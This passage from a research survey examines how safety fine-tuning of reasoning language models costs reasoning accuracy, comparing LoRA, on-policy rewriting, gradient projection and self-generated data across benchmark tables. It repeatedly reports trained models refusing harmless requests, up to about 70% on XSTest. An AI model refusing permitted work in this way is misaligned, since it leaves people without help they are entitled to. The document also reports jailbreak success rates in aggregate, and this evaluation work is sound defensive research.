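where $C$ is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, and $d_{\text{old}}$ measures how many directions the old task depends on. With five directions too many and $d_{\text{old}} = 118.5$, the first term is 4% of $C$. With one too many and $d_{\text{old}} = 1.2$, it is 83%. LoRA should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple, as refusal may be, and the old ability is complex, as reasoning may be.

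Xue and Mirzasoleiman checked this prediction on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary model, with instruction following as the old task. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness. The result fits the theory, but this model was also smaller than the others and came from a different family, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

Lee and colleagues used ThinkSafe's method, which trains on self-generated data, to train Qwen3-0.6B with LoRA. Fu and colleagues reproduced the method with full training. On each paper's own set of reasoning tests, the loss was 1.0 points with LoRA and 7.4 points with full training. The table uses only the three tests that both papers share (GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA).

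| Qwen3-0.6B with ThinkSafe | LoRA | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before (%) | 56.5 | 59.9 |
| Reasoning after (%) | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| Harmful responses on HarmBench before (%) | 68.4 | 83.2 |
| Harmful responses on HarmBench after (%) | 40.4 | 7.6 |

On these tests, accuracy fell 1.0 points with LoRA and 9.3 with full training. Both teams used the same learning rate and up to three epochs. Fu and colleagues used batches eight times as large, so each epoch had about an eighth as many updates, yet their model lost far more accuracy and also became much safer. LoRA's smaller drop in accuracy may therefore come partly from teaching the model less, and a fair comparison would need two equally safe models.

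Xie and colleagues also tested QLoRA, a compressed form of LoRA, on original and rewritten DirectRefusal data. The table's three safety figures are the shares of safe responses on JBB-Behaviors (a set of 100 harmful requests), StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak.

| s1.1-7B | GPQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 28.0 / 38.0 / 48.8 |
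| QLoRA, original data | 43.4 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 28.0 / 38.0 / 48.8 |
| QLoRA, rewritten data | 44.9 | 80.8 | 82.9 | 28.2 | 99.0 / 100.0 / 97.2 |

After training on the original data, all three safety scores, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro were exactly at their starting values. Either training hardly changed the model, or the run or its evaluation went wrong. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used LoRA with the same dataset and got much safer models, so the data doesn't explain the unchanged scores. The comparison therefore can't show whether rewriting preserves reasoning under QLoRA.

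On rewritten data, QLoRA made the model slightly safer than full training did, and the average reasoning score was 59.2% with QLoRA and 48.7% with full training. The 9-point loss that remained after rewriting disappeared with QLoRA. However, QLoRA also used one fifth of the learning rate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from LoRA or from the lower learning rate.

The data still matters with a gentler method such as LoRA. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points when Lee and colleagues trained it this way on R1-1.5B's responses.

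### Do safety updates work against reasoning?

Safety and reasoning may require opposite changes to the same weights. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that removes the part of each safety update that opposes reasoning.

The method starts with SFT on safe responses to 100 prompts from STAR-1, then uses reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful requests and problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. GPT-4o grades each response to a harmful request on whether the trace assesses the request's safety, the response contains harmful material, the trace and answer agree, and the answer offers useful advice.

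At each step, let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety loss and $g_r$ the gradient of the reasoning loss. Their inner product, $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$, is positive if they point in broadly the same direction and negative if they conflict. For a small step of size $\eta$, the safety update changes reasoning performance by about $\eta\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$, so a negative inner product means a loss. SAVeR² replaces $g_s$ with

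$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

This is the closest gradient to $g_s$ that does not conflict with $g_r$. For example, if a model has only two weights, with $g_r = (0, 1)$ and $g_s = (3, -2)$, the inner product is $-2$, so the correction adds $2g_r$ and gives $(3, 0)$. This removes the safety update to the second weight and leaves the update to the first unchanged.

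Training then moves the weights using the combined gradient $u = \tilde{g}_s + \beta g_r$, where $\beta$ sets the importance of reasoning. If $u_t$ is this gradient at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the step size, Sun and colleagues prove that the total loss of reasoning performance after $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\left(\eta_1^2\|u_1\|^2 + \eta_2^2\|u_2\|^2 + \dots + \eta_T^2\|u_T\|^2\right)$$

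where $L$ limits how quickly the reasoning gradient can change as the weights move. The guarantee is called first-order because it removes the part of the loss that is proportional to the step size. What remains is proportional to the square of the step size. If the gradients stay about the same size, taking twice as many steps of half the length halves the bound, but the bound is never zero.

The guarantee covers only the kinds of reasoning problems in the training mixture. The method also selects the reasoning problems that conflict least with the safety update, in order to keep more of that update. This weakens the protection for the problems on which safety training is most likely to harm performance.

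The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and the knowledge test MMLU.

| Target model | Before training | STAR-1 | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 45.94 | 43.45 | 47.39 |
| R1-7B | 65.50 | 61.46 | 64.82 |
| R1-14B | 73.35 | 68.70 | 73.84 |

R1-7B's average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, compared with 82.8% for STAR-1. Sun and colleagues describe the safety tax as effectively eliminated, but R1-7B still lost 0.7 points overall and 6 points on LiveCodeBench.

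The projection explains only a small part of these results. When Sun and colleagues left it out, R1-7B's score fell from 93.1% to 90.6% on MATH-500 and from 33.7% to 32.5% on LiveCodeBench. Leaving out the reasoning problems lowered the MATH-500 score by the same amount and the LiveCodeBench score by more, to 30.1%. Practising mathematics and programming during safety training therefore seems to matter at least as much as removing the conflict.

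Mismatched data could also harm reasoning by causing gradient conflict. Researchers could check this by computing $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ for the original and rewritten refusals, using the same mathematics problems for both. If rewriting works by reducing conflict, the gradient from the rewritten refusals should oppose the reasoning gradient less.

### Does memorising rules make reasoning rigid?

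Some safety data is made by context distillation, which teaches a model to apply explicit rules. A developer generates traces with the rules in the prompt, then trains the model on those traces with the rules removed. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) argues that this limits reasoning because the model learns to rigidly associate memorised rules with refusal.

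Its alternative gives the model a tool for looking up the safety rules and lets it decide when to use the tool. Models tended to consult the rules too readily during reinforcement learning, so the method adjusts the rewards to counteract this. The paper reports better overall performance than its baselines.

This explanation could apply to STAR-1, whose traces quote a written policy. But it can't be the main explanation for the tax, because DirectRefusal contains no rules and did more than twice as much damage to s1.1-7B as STAR-1. The template traces of Zhang and colleagues are further evidence against it. They follow a very rigid procedure, checking each request against eight fixed categories of harm, yet they lowered reasoning accuracy by only 0.7 points on average.

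### How can a model's own words do harm?

Kim and colleagues found that training a model on its own correct solutions can make it much worse at mathematics. They attribute this to the loss of expressions of uncertainty. Reasoning models often write words such as "wait" or "hmm" before they check a step or try another approach. For example, a model that has added up the sides of a shape might write, "Wait, I counted one side twice", and correct its total. Without such expressions, it may leave a mistake uncorrected.

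The researchers first measured how a model's writing changes when it already has a solution. They gave R1-7B the 100 hard problems with different amounts of help, then counted how often it used ten words that signal doubt, including "maybe", "perhaps" and "check".

| Text supplied with the problem | Correct answers | Average tokens | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
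| Solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Response the model wrote earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including the trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When the model could see the full solution, it wrote a seventh as much text and used almost no words expressing doubt. Kim and colleagues then trained R1-7B with supervised fine-tuning on 800 correct responses, written either without help or with the full solution visible.

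| R1-7B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Own responses, written without help | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Own responses, written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

The same model wrote both sets of responses, and both sets were correct. Training on the responses written without help changed the scores very little, while training on the guided ones lowered them by 25 to 35 points. The guided responses were about a sixth as long, so a larger amount of training text can't explain the drop.

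On-policy training did not prevent a loss of reasoning performance in a study by Kim and colleagues. They tested a form of on-policy self-distillation in which a frozen copy of the model receives the solution. R1-7B's performance fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023. The losses were smaller when the copy received the solution without its reasoning trace.

To test whether the lack of words expressing doubt contributed to these losses, the researchers penalised the ten words during ordinary reinforcement learning. The model's responses became shorter and its performance declined, though less than with self-distillation. This is evidence that suppressing doubt harms performance, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of doubt from that of length, because a model that stops expressing doubt also stops doing the extra checks that make its responses longer.

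These results are consistent with the mismatch hypothesis, but they contradict the idea that a model's own words are always safe to train on. With the answer in its prompt, a model is likely to write a confident, direct solution that it would be unlikely to write from the problem alone. Rewritten safety data has the same weakness, since the model writes it with the original refusal in its prompt.

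STAR-1 gives some reason to worry that rewriting safety data could damage reasoning in the same way. Rewriting turned its exploratory traces into short summaries and recovered a smaller share of the lost accuracy than it did for the other two datasets. This may be because rewriting made the wording more familiar but removed the checking. Rewriting helped most with DirectRefusal, which had no expressions of doubt to lose.

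Suppressing doubt may do less harm in safety training than in mathematics training. Kim and colleagues trained the model on confident solutions to mathematics problems, whereas safety data teaches confidence about harmful requests, and that habit would have to spread to mathematics. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, every rewritten dataset also preserved more reasoning than its original, so any harm from suppressing doubt was smaller than the benefit of rewriting.

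ThinkSafe should carry less of this risk. Its instruction tells the model to refuse but gives it no reasoning to copy, which resembles supplying a solution without its trace. R1-7B kept most of its words of doubt when it was given only the solution. ThinkSafe's model also answers harmless prompts without help. Counting the same ten words in a model's mathematics answers before and after safety training would show whether either method suppresses them.

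Keeping all expressions of doubt in safety data could make a model easier to attack. Zhang and colleagues found that many of DeepSeek-R1's safe responses rejected a harmful request but hesitated over its framing, such as whether to play the character the prompt asked for. When they removed these examples from data already cleared of other risky patterns, the success rate of attacks on R1-7B fell from 45% to 21%. A developer may therefore want traces that are decisive about harmful requests, along with harmless problems on which the model still questions its own work.

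## What does rewriting on-policy do to safety itself?

Xie and colleagues' results only partly support the suspicion that on-policy rewriting preserves reasoning simply by teaching less safety. Rewriting DirectRefusal made their models easier to trick with disguised requests, but rewriting STAR-1 made the model safer overall and slightly better at reasoning.

Over-refusal is harder to assess because it was not measured in the models trained on rewritten data. Tests of self-generated data suggest that it matters. ThinkSafe made five models much safer, but they then refused between 8% and 27% of the harmless prompts in one test.

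### Did rewriting weaken the safety lesson?

Xie and colleagues used four safety tests. The first three columns below give the percentage of safe replies, and the last gives the percentage of harmful ones.

| Model and training data | JBB-Behaviors | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | BeaverTails (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, before training | 28.0 | 38.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 100.0 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 1.2 |
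| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 99.0 | 98.7 | 91.2 | 1.9 |
| STAR-1, original | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.6 | 17.1 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 99.0 | 98.1 | 97.2 | 4.8 |
| R1-ACT, original | 97.0 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 40.0 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 97.0 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 39.9 |
| s1.1-32B, before training | 20.0 | 22.7 | 40.0 | 59.5 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 100.0 | 99.4 | 91.6 | 0.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 100.0 | 99.7 | 82.0 | 2.7 |

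With DirectRefusal, training on the rewrites made the models less safe mainly on WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise the harmful request. The 7B model gave 22 unsafe replies to 250 prompts after training on the rewrites, compared with 3 after training on the originals. The 32B model gave 45, compared with 21. These differences are too large to come from the choice of prompts. A second set of rewrites, made with a slightly different rewriting prompt, gave almost the same result on the 7B model (92.0% safe, compared with 91.2% for the first set).

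Some of the safety lost on WildJailbreak may not have been worth having. After training on the original DirectRefusal data, the 7B model also refused about half of the harmless XSTest prompts, and a model that refuses so readily will reject many disguised requests without recognizing them as harmful. It also solved only 10.2% of MATH-500 problems, so it may have failed to write a usable harmful answer even when it complied. If training on the rewritten data made the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, it would have refused fewer XSTest prompts as its WildJailbreak results declined. We can't check this without XSTest scores for the rewritten data.

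The other two datasets don't show the same trade-off between safety and reasoning. Rewriting STAR-1 reduced harmful answers on BeaverTails from 171 to 48 out of 1,000, although the model did slightly worse on JBB-Behaviors and StrongREJECT. Rewriting R1-ACT raised average reasoning accuracy by 21 points and left the first three safety scores unchanged. Identical scores are a little surprising for two models that differ so much in reasoning, but scores near 100% leave little room for difference.

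The safety gained from rewritten data also depends on the training settings. After training on rewritten DirectRefusal data, 97.2% of replies on WildJailbreak were safe with QLoRA, compared with 91.2% with full training.

A theoretical result from Lee and colleagues points the same way. Let $\delta$ be the KL divergence between a set of safe training responses and the trained model. The share of the model's responses that fail the safety filter is then at most

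$$1 - e^{-\delta}$$

This follows from their formula for the unavoidable part of the mismatch. With the trained model in place of the target model, the formula gives $\delta \ge -\log\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the trained model's responses that pass. If $\delta$ is 0.1, at most 9.5% of the responses fail. A model that responded safely 30% of the time before training is certain to do so more often afterward if training brings $\delta$ below 1.204 nats.

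If all the responses pass the filter, the bound depends on how closely the model fits them, not on who wrote them. But the bound covers only the kinds of prompts in the training data, and DGR has no safety filter.

### What can a model learn from ten examples?

DGR, ThinkSafe and OPSA all assume that the target model already recognises harmful requests, as Yong and Bach found, and mainly needs to act on that knowledge.

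Xie and colleagues tested the idea by training s1.1-7B on only ten original examples from each dataset. Average safety on the first three tests rose from 38.3% to between 88.4% and 98.2%. The table compares these models with those trained on the full datasets. The last column is the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model did not refuse.

| Training data | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | BeaverTails (harmful) | XSTest |
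|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 100.0 |
| DirectRefusal, 10 examples | 87.9 | 85.6 | 5.7 | 51.8 |
| DirectRefusal, 1,000 examples | 99.7 | 98.8 | 1.2 | 49.8 |
| STAR-1, 10 examples | 98.1 | 98.4 | 3.1 | 30.2 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples | 99.7 | 95.6 | 17.1 | 49.2 |
| R1-ACT, 10 examples | 75.4 | 96.8 | 28.8 | 43.8 |
| R1-ACT, 959 examples | 98.1 | 100.0 | 40.0 | 81.2 |

Ten examples cannot teach a model about every kind of harm in these tests, so the model must have relied on what it had learned earlier. Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has.

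The XSTest results suggest that this knowledge is crude. After training on ten STAR-1 examples, the model refused about 70% of the harmless prompts. It may have acted on a rough sense of what sounds dangerous, or just become more inclined to refuse, and the safety tests can't distinguish between the two.

All ten of the R1-ACT examples were harmful, whereas the full dataset includes 100 harmless ones. Xie and colleagues credit the harmless examples for the rise in the XSTest score from 43.8% to 81.2%. When In and colleagues added harmless examples to R1-ACT, they saw a similar improvement in R1-7B, which supports this explanation. Learning when not to refuse seems to take more examples than learning to refuse, which may take very few.

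### Could fewer examples replace rewriting?

If a few examples are nearly enough for safety, a developer might avoid much of the safety tax by training on fewer original examples. With STAR-1, ten original examples made the model about as safe as the full rewritten dataset did, with scores of 98.4% and 97.2% on WildJailbreak and harmful rates of 3.1% and 4.8% on BeaverTails. With DirectRefusal, the full rewritten dataset gave better safety, for example 98.7% on StrongREJECT compared with 87.9%.

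Xie and colleagues don't report reasoning scores for the ten-example models. The closest evidence is from their experiments with dataset size, where accuracy was 56.6% after training on 100 original DirectRefusal examples and 66.4% after training on 600 rewritten ones. That 9.8-point gap is smaller than the 12.6-point gap between their two supposedly identical runs on 600 originals. It is therefore uncertain whether rewriting preserved more reasoning than training on fewer originals would have, especially since ten examples would probably do less damage than 100.

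Training on very few safety examples may make the model refuse many harmless requests, and the results could depend heavily on which examples the developer picks. To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would need to vary the number of original and rewritten examples, then compare reasoning and over-refusal among equally safe models.

### What if the model cannot recognise harm?

A model does not need to recognise harm to write the training data in DGR or ThinkSafe, because DGR gives it a refusal to restate and ThinkSafe labels the prompt as harmful in its instruction. The model needs that ability after training, when it has to judge new prompts without such help.

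A model without this knowledge might learn superficial cues instead. For example, it might learn from the request to read a flatmate's diary that it should refuse anything done "without her noticing". It would then refuse to help plan a surprise birthday party and still answer a harmful request that lacked the phrase. Rewriting the refusals in the model's own words would not solve this problem. The model would need more varied examples, including harmless ones, or reliable explanations of why particular requests are harmful.

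External data might supply these explanations, but the available results don't show that it does. In Lee and colleagues' tests, R1-8B gave harmful answers to 26.5% of StrongREJECT requests after training with ThinkSafe, compared with 3.5% after training with STAR-1, whose traces cite written policies. But DirectRefusal, which contains no explanations, lowered the rate further, to 0.6%. Both external datasets also made the model refuse more harmless XSTest prompts (12.0% with STAR-1 and 50.0% with DirectRefusal, compared with 1.6% with ThinkSafe). Broader refusal may therefore explain their advantage better than new knowledge about harm.

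R1-1.5B improved little with any of these datasets. It gave harmful answers to 82.1% of StrongREJECT requests before training, 74.1% after ThinkSafe and 77.0% after STAR-1. The model may have lacked the relevant knowledge, or training with LoRA may have changed it too little. When Fu and colleagues trained all of its weights on ThinkSafe data, the rate fell to 57.5%, which suggests that LoRA was at least part of the problem.

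### How often do safer models refuse harmless requests?

When Fu and colleagues compared ThinkSafe and OPSA, they measured over-refusal on XSTest and on the harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. Each cell below gives the average percentage of harmful replies on three safety tests, then the percentage of harmless WildJailbreak prompts the model refused. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Before training | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
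|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 0.2 | 46.7 / 3.0 | 19.0 / 24.4 | 15.4 / 7.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 0.0 | 40.5 / 0.8 | 13.8 / 7.6 | 3.9 / 20.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 0.5 | 34.0 / 0.6 | 1.1 / 14.9 | 1.9 / 11.3 |
| R1-1.5B | 73.3 / 0.5 | 51.1 / 3.0 | 42.0 / 27.0 | 32.3 / 8.7 |
| R1-8B | 54.8 / 0.5 | 34.4 / 1.6 | 10.0 / 14.6 | 8.8 / 8.1 |

ThinkSafe and OPSA both made every model much safer, but also made it refuse more harmless prompts. OPSA caused fewer of these refusals on four of the five models. This may be because OPSA instructs its frozen copy to answer harmless prompts helpfully, while ThinkSafe has no such instruction. The exception was Qwen3-1.7B, which refused 20.8% of the harmless prompts after OPSA and 7.6% after ThinkSafe. OPSA also reduced harmful replies the most relative to ThinkSafe on this model, so some of that gain probably came from refusing more often in general.

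XSTest detects little of this over-refusal. After ThinkSafe, none of the five models refused more than 5.1% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but R1-1.5B refused 27.0% of WildJailbreak's. Lee and colleagues measured over-refusal only on XSTest, where ThinkSafe's refusal rates were between 0.4% and 6.4%. Those rates don't show how their models would treat harmless prompts that resemble attempts to trick a model.

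SafeChain's external responses caused few unnecessary refusals but improved safety much less. Qwen3-8B's share of harmful replies even rose, from 27.3% to 34.0%. When Lee and colleagues trained a model on SafeChain with LoRA, its share of harmful replies on StrongREJECT also rose, from 4.5% to 39.0%. So training on external data does not guarantee a safer model, even when every response has passed a safety filter.

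### Do the models resist jailbreaks?

Fu and colleagues also tested the five models against four families of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to give answers it would normally refuse. The tests covered 159 kinds of harmful behaviour. The attacks' average success rate was lower with OPSA than with ThinkSafe in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and attack, and the same in one.

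Both methods made attacks much less successful, and the difference between them was small. Averaged over all 20 combinations, attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time before safety training, 12.2% after ThinkSafe and 10.9% after OPSA. ThinkSafe had the lower average success rate across the four families on three of the five models, so training on current outputs gave no consistent advantage in resisting jailbreaks.

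Average success rates can also make a model seem safer than it is, because an attacker can try many times. If each attempt independently has a 1.4% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Fu and colleagues therefore counted the harmful behaviours that an attack produced at least once. For one family of attacks on Qwen3-8B, the average success rate was 1.4% after ThinkSafe and 0.7% after OPSA, but the attacks succeeded at least once for 90.6% and 61.6% of the behaviours, respectively. By this stricter measure, OPSA did better in 14 of the 20 combinations, again with one tie.

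### Can self-generated data teach a narrow boundary?

Some developers want a model to answer certain requests on a subject but refuse others, for example to explain an election but not write propaganda about it. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila and colleagues used self-generated data to teach Qwen3-8B this distinction.

The model trained on political refusals alone refused 74% of harmless XSTest prompts. It also gave unsafe replies to 0.14% of requests on three general safety tests, down from 26.26% before that training, so it would look like one of the safest models in this research if judged by those tests alone.

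Adding harmless prompts reduced this over-refusal, and reduced it more when the model wrote the responses itself. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless SafeChain prompts, paired with either SafeChain's external responses or Qwen3-8B's own. The model refused 15.2% of harmless XSTest prompts after training with the external responses and 5.2% after training with its own. In a second version, which repaired gaps in the refusal data, the rates were 25.2% and 4.4%. Repeating training with a different random seed changed XSTest results by up to 8 points, so the larger gap in the second comparison is more convincing. Training with the model's own responses also led to slightly more unsafe replies on the general safety tests.

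For harmless prompts, the researchers used a KL loss that kept the model's probabilities close to those of the original model at each token of a response, rather than training it to copy the response. This target was the same for both sets of responses, so only the text it was applied to differed. One plausible explanation is that training on the model's own responses protects its behaviour on the kind of text it actually produces when it answers a question. However, a classifier screened only the model's own responses for refusals, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of who wrote the responses.

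To teach the boundary more precisely, López-Ávila and colleagues created pairs of harmless and harmful prompts on the same topic. In one pair, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one is a request for an argument that the agency's enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. They tested the model on 1,539 new pairs before and after adding about 5,000 harmless prompts of this kind to its training data.

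| | Without the added prompts | With the added prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful prompts refused | 91.88% | 87.72% |

The model refused about 443 fewer harmless prompts and about 64 fewer harmful ones. In a similar experiment, R1-7B's refusal rate fell from 82.0% to 28.7% on harmless prompts and from 85.3% to 81.0% on harmful ones. The choice of harmless prompts therefore greatly affects the refusal boundary, even when the target model writes the responses. Where to draw that boundary is itself a political judgement, and López-Ávila and colleagues warn that too much refusal could restrict legitimate access to civic information.

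### How much depends on the safety classifier?

Lee and colleagues used Llama-Guard both to filter ThinkSafe's training data and to identify harmful responses in their tests. If Llama-Guard consistently misclassifies a certain kind of harmful response as safe, such responses can enter the training data, and the tests will not detect the resulting behaviour.

ThinkSafe repeated the experiments with WildGuard as the filter, and the safety averages of all seven models changed by less than one point. The paper concludes that its method does not depend on a particular classifier. But Llama-Guard still judged whether replies were harmful, so the experiment does not address errors in those judgments. Changing the filter may also have changed very little of the data, since Llama-Guard had rejected less than 5% of the steered responses from six of the seven models.

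The filter matters more when a developer's definition of harm differs from the classifier's. Llama-Guard's elections category covers only factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes. Persuasive propaganda with no such errors could pass, and ThinkSafe would then train the model to write it. The refusal check that López-Ávila and colleagues used instead avoids this problem only if the prompts already have reliable labels, because it does not determine whether the model should have refused.

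OPSA doesn't filter its training responses, but Fu and colleagues used safety judgements to choose its instruction and Llama-Guard to test the results. Xie and colleagues also used Llama-Guard for most of their safety tests, and corrected known errors by hand. After training on R1-ACT, s1.1-7B gave safe replies to at least 97% of the prompts in each test that used Llama-Guard, while BeaverTails' own moderation model classed 40% of s1.1-7B's replies to BeaverTails questions as harmful. These results came from different questions as well as different judges. R1-ACT's harmful examples also end without an answer, so the trained model may have left many answers blank, and the two judges may score a blank answer differently. Running both judges on the same replies would show how much of the gap comes from the judges.
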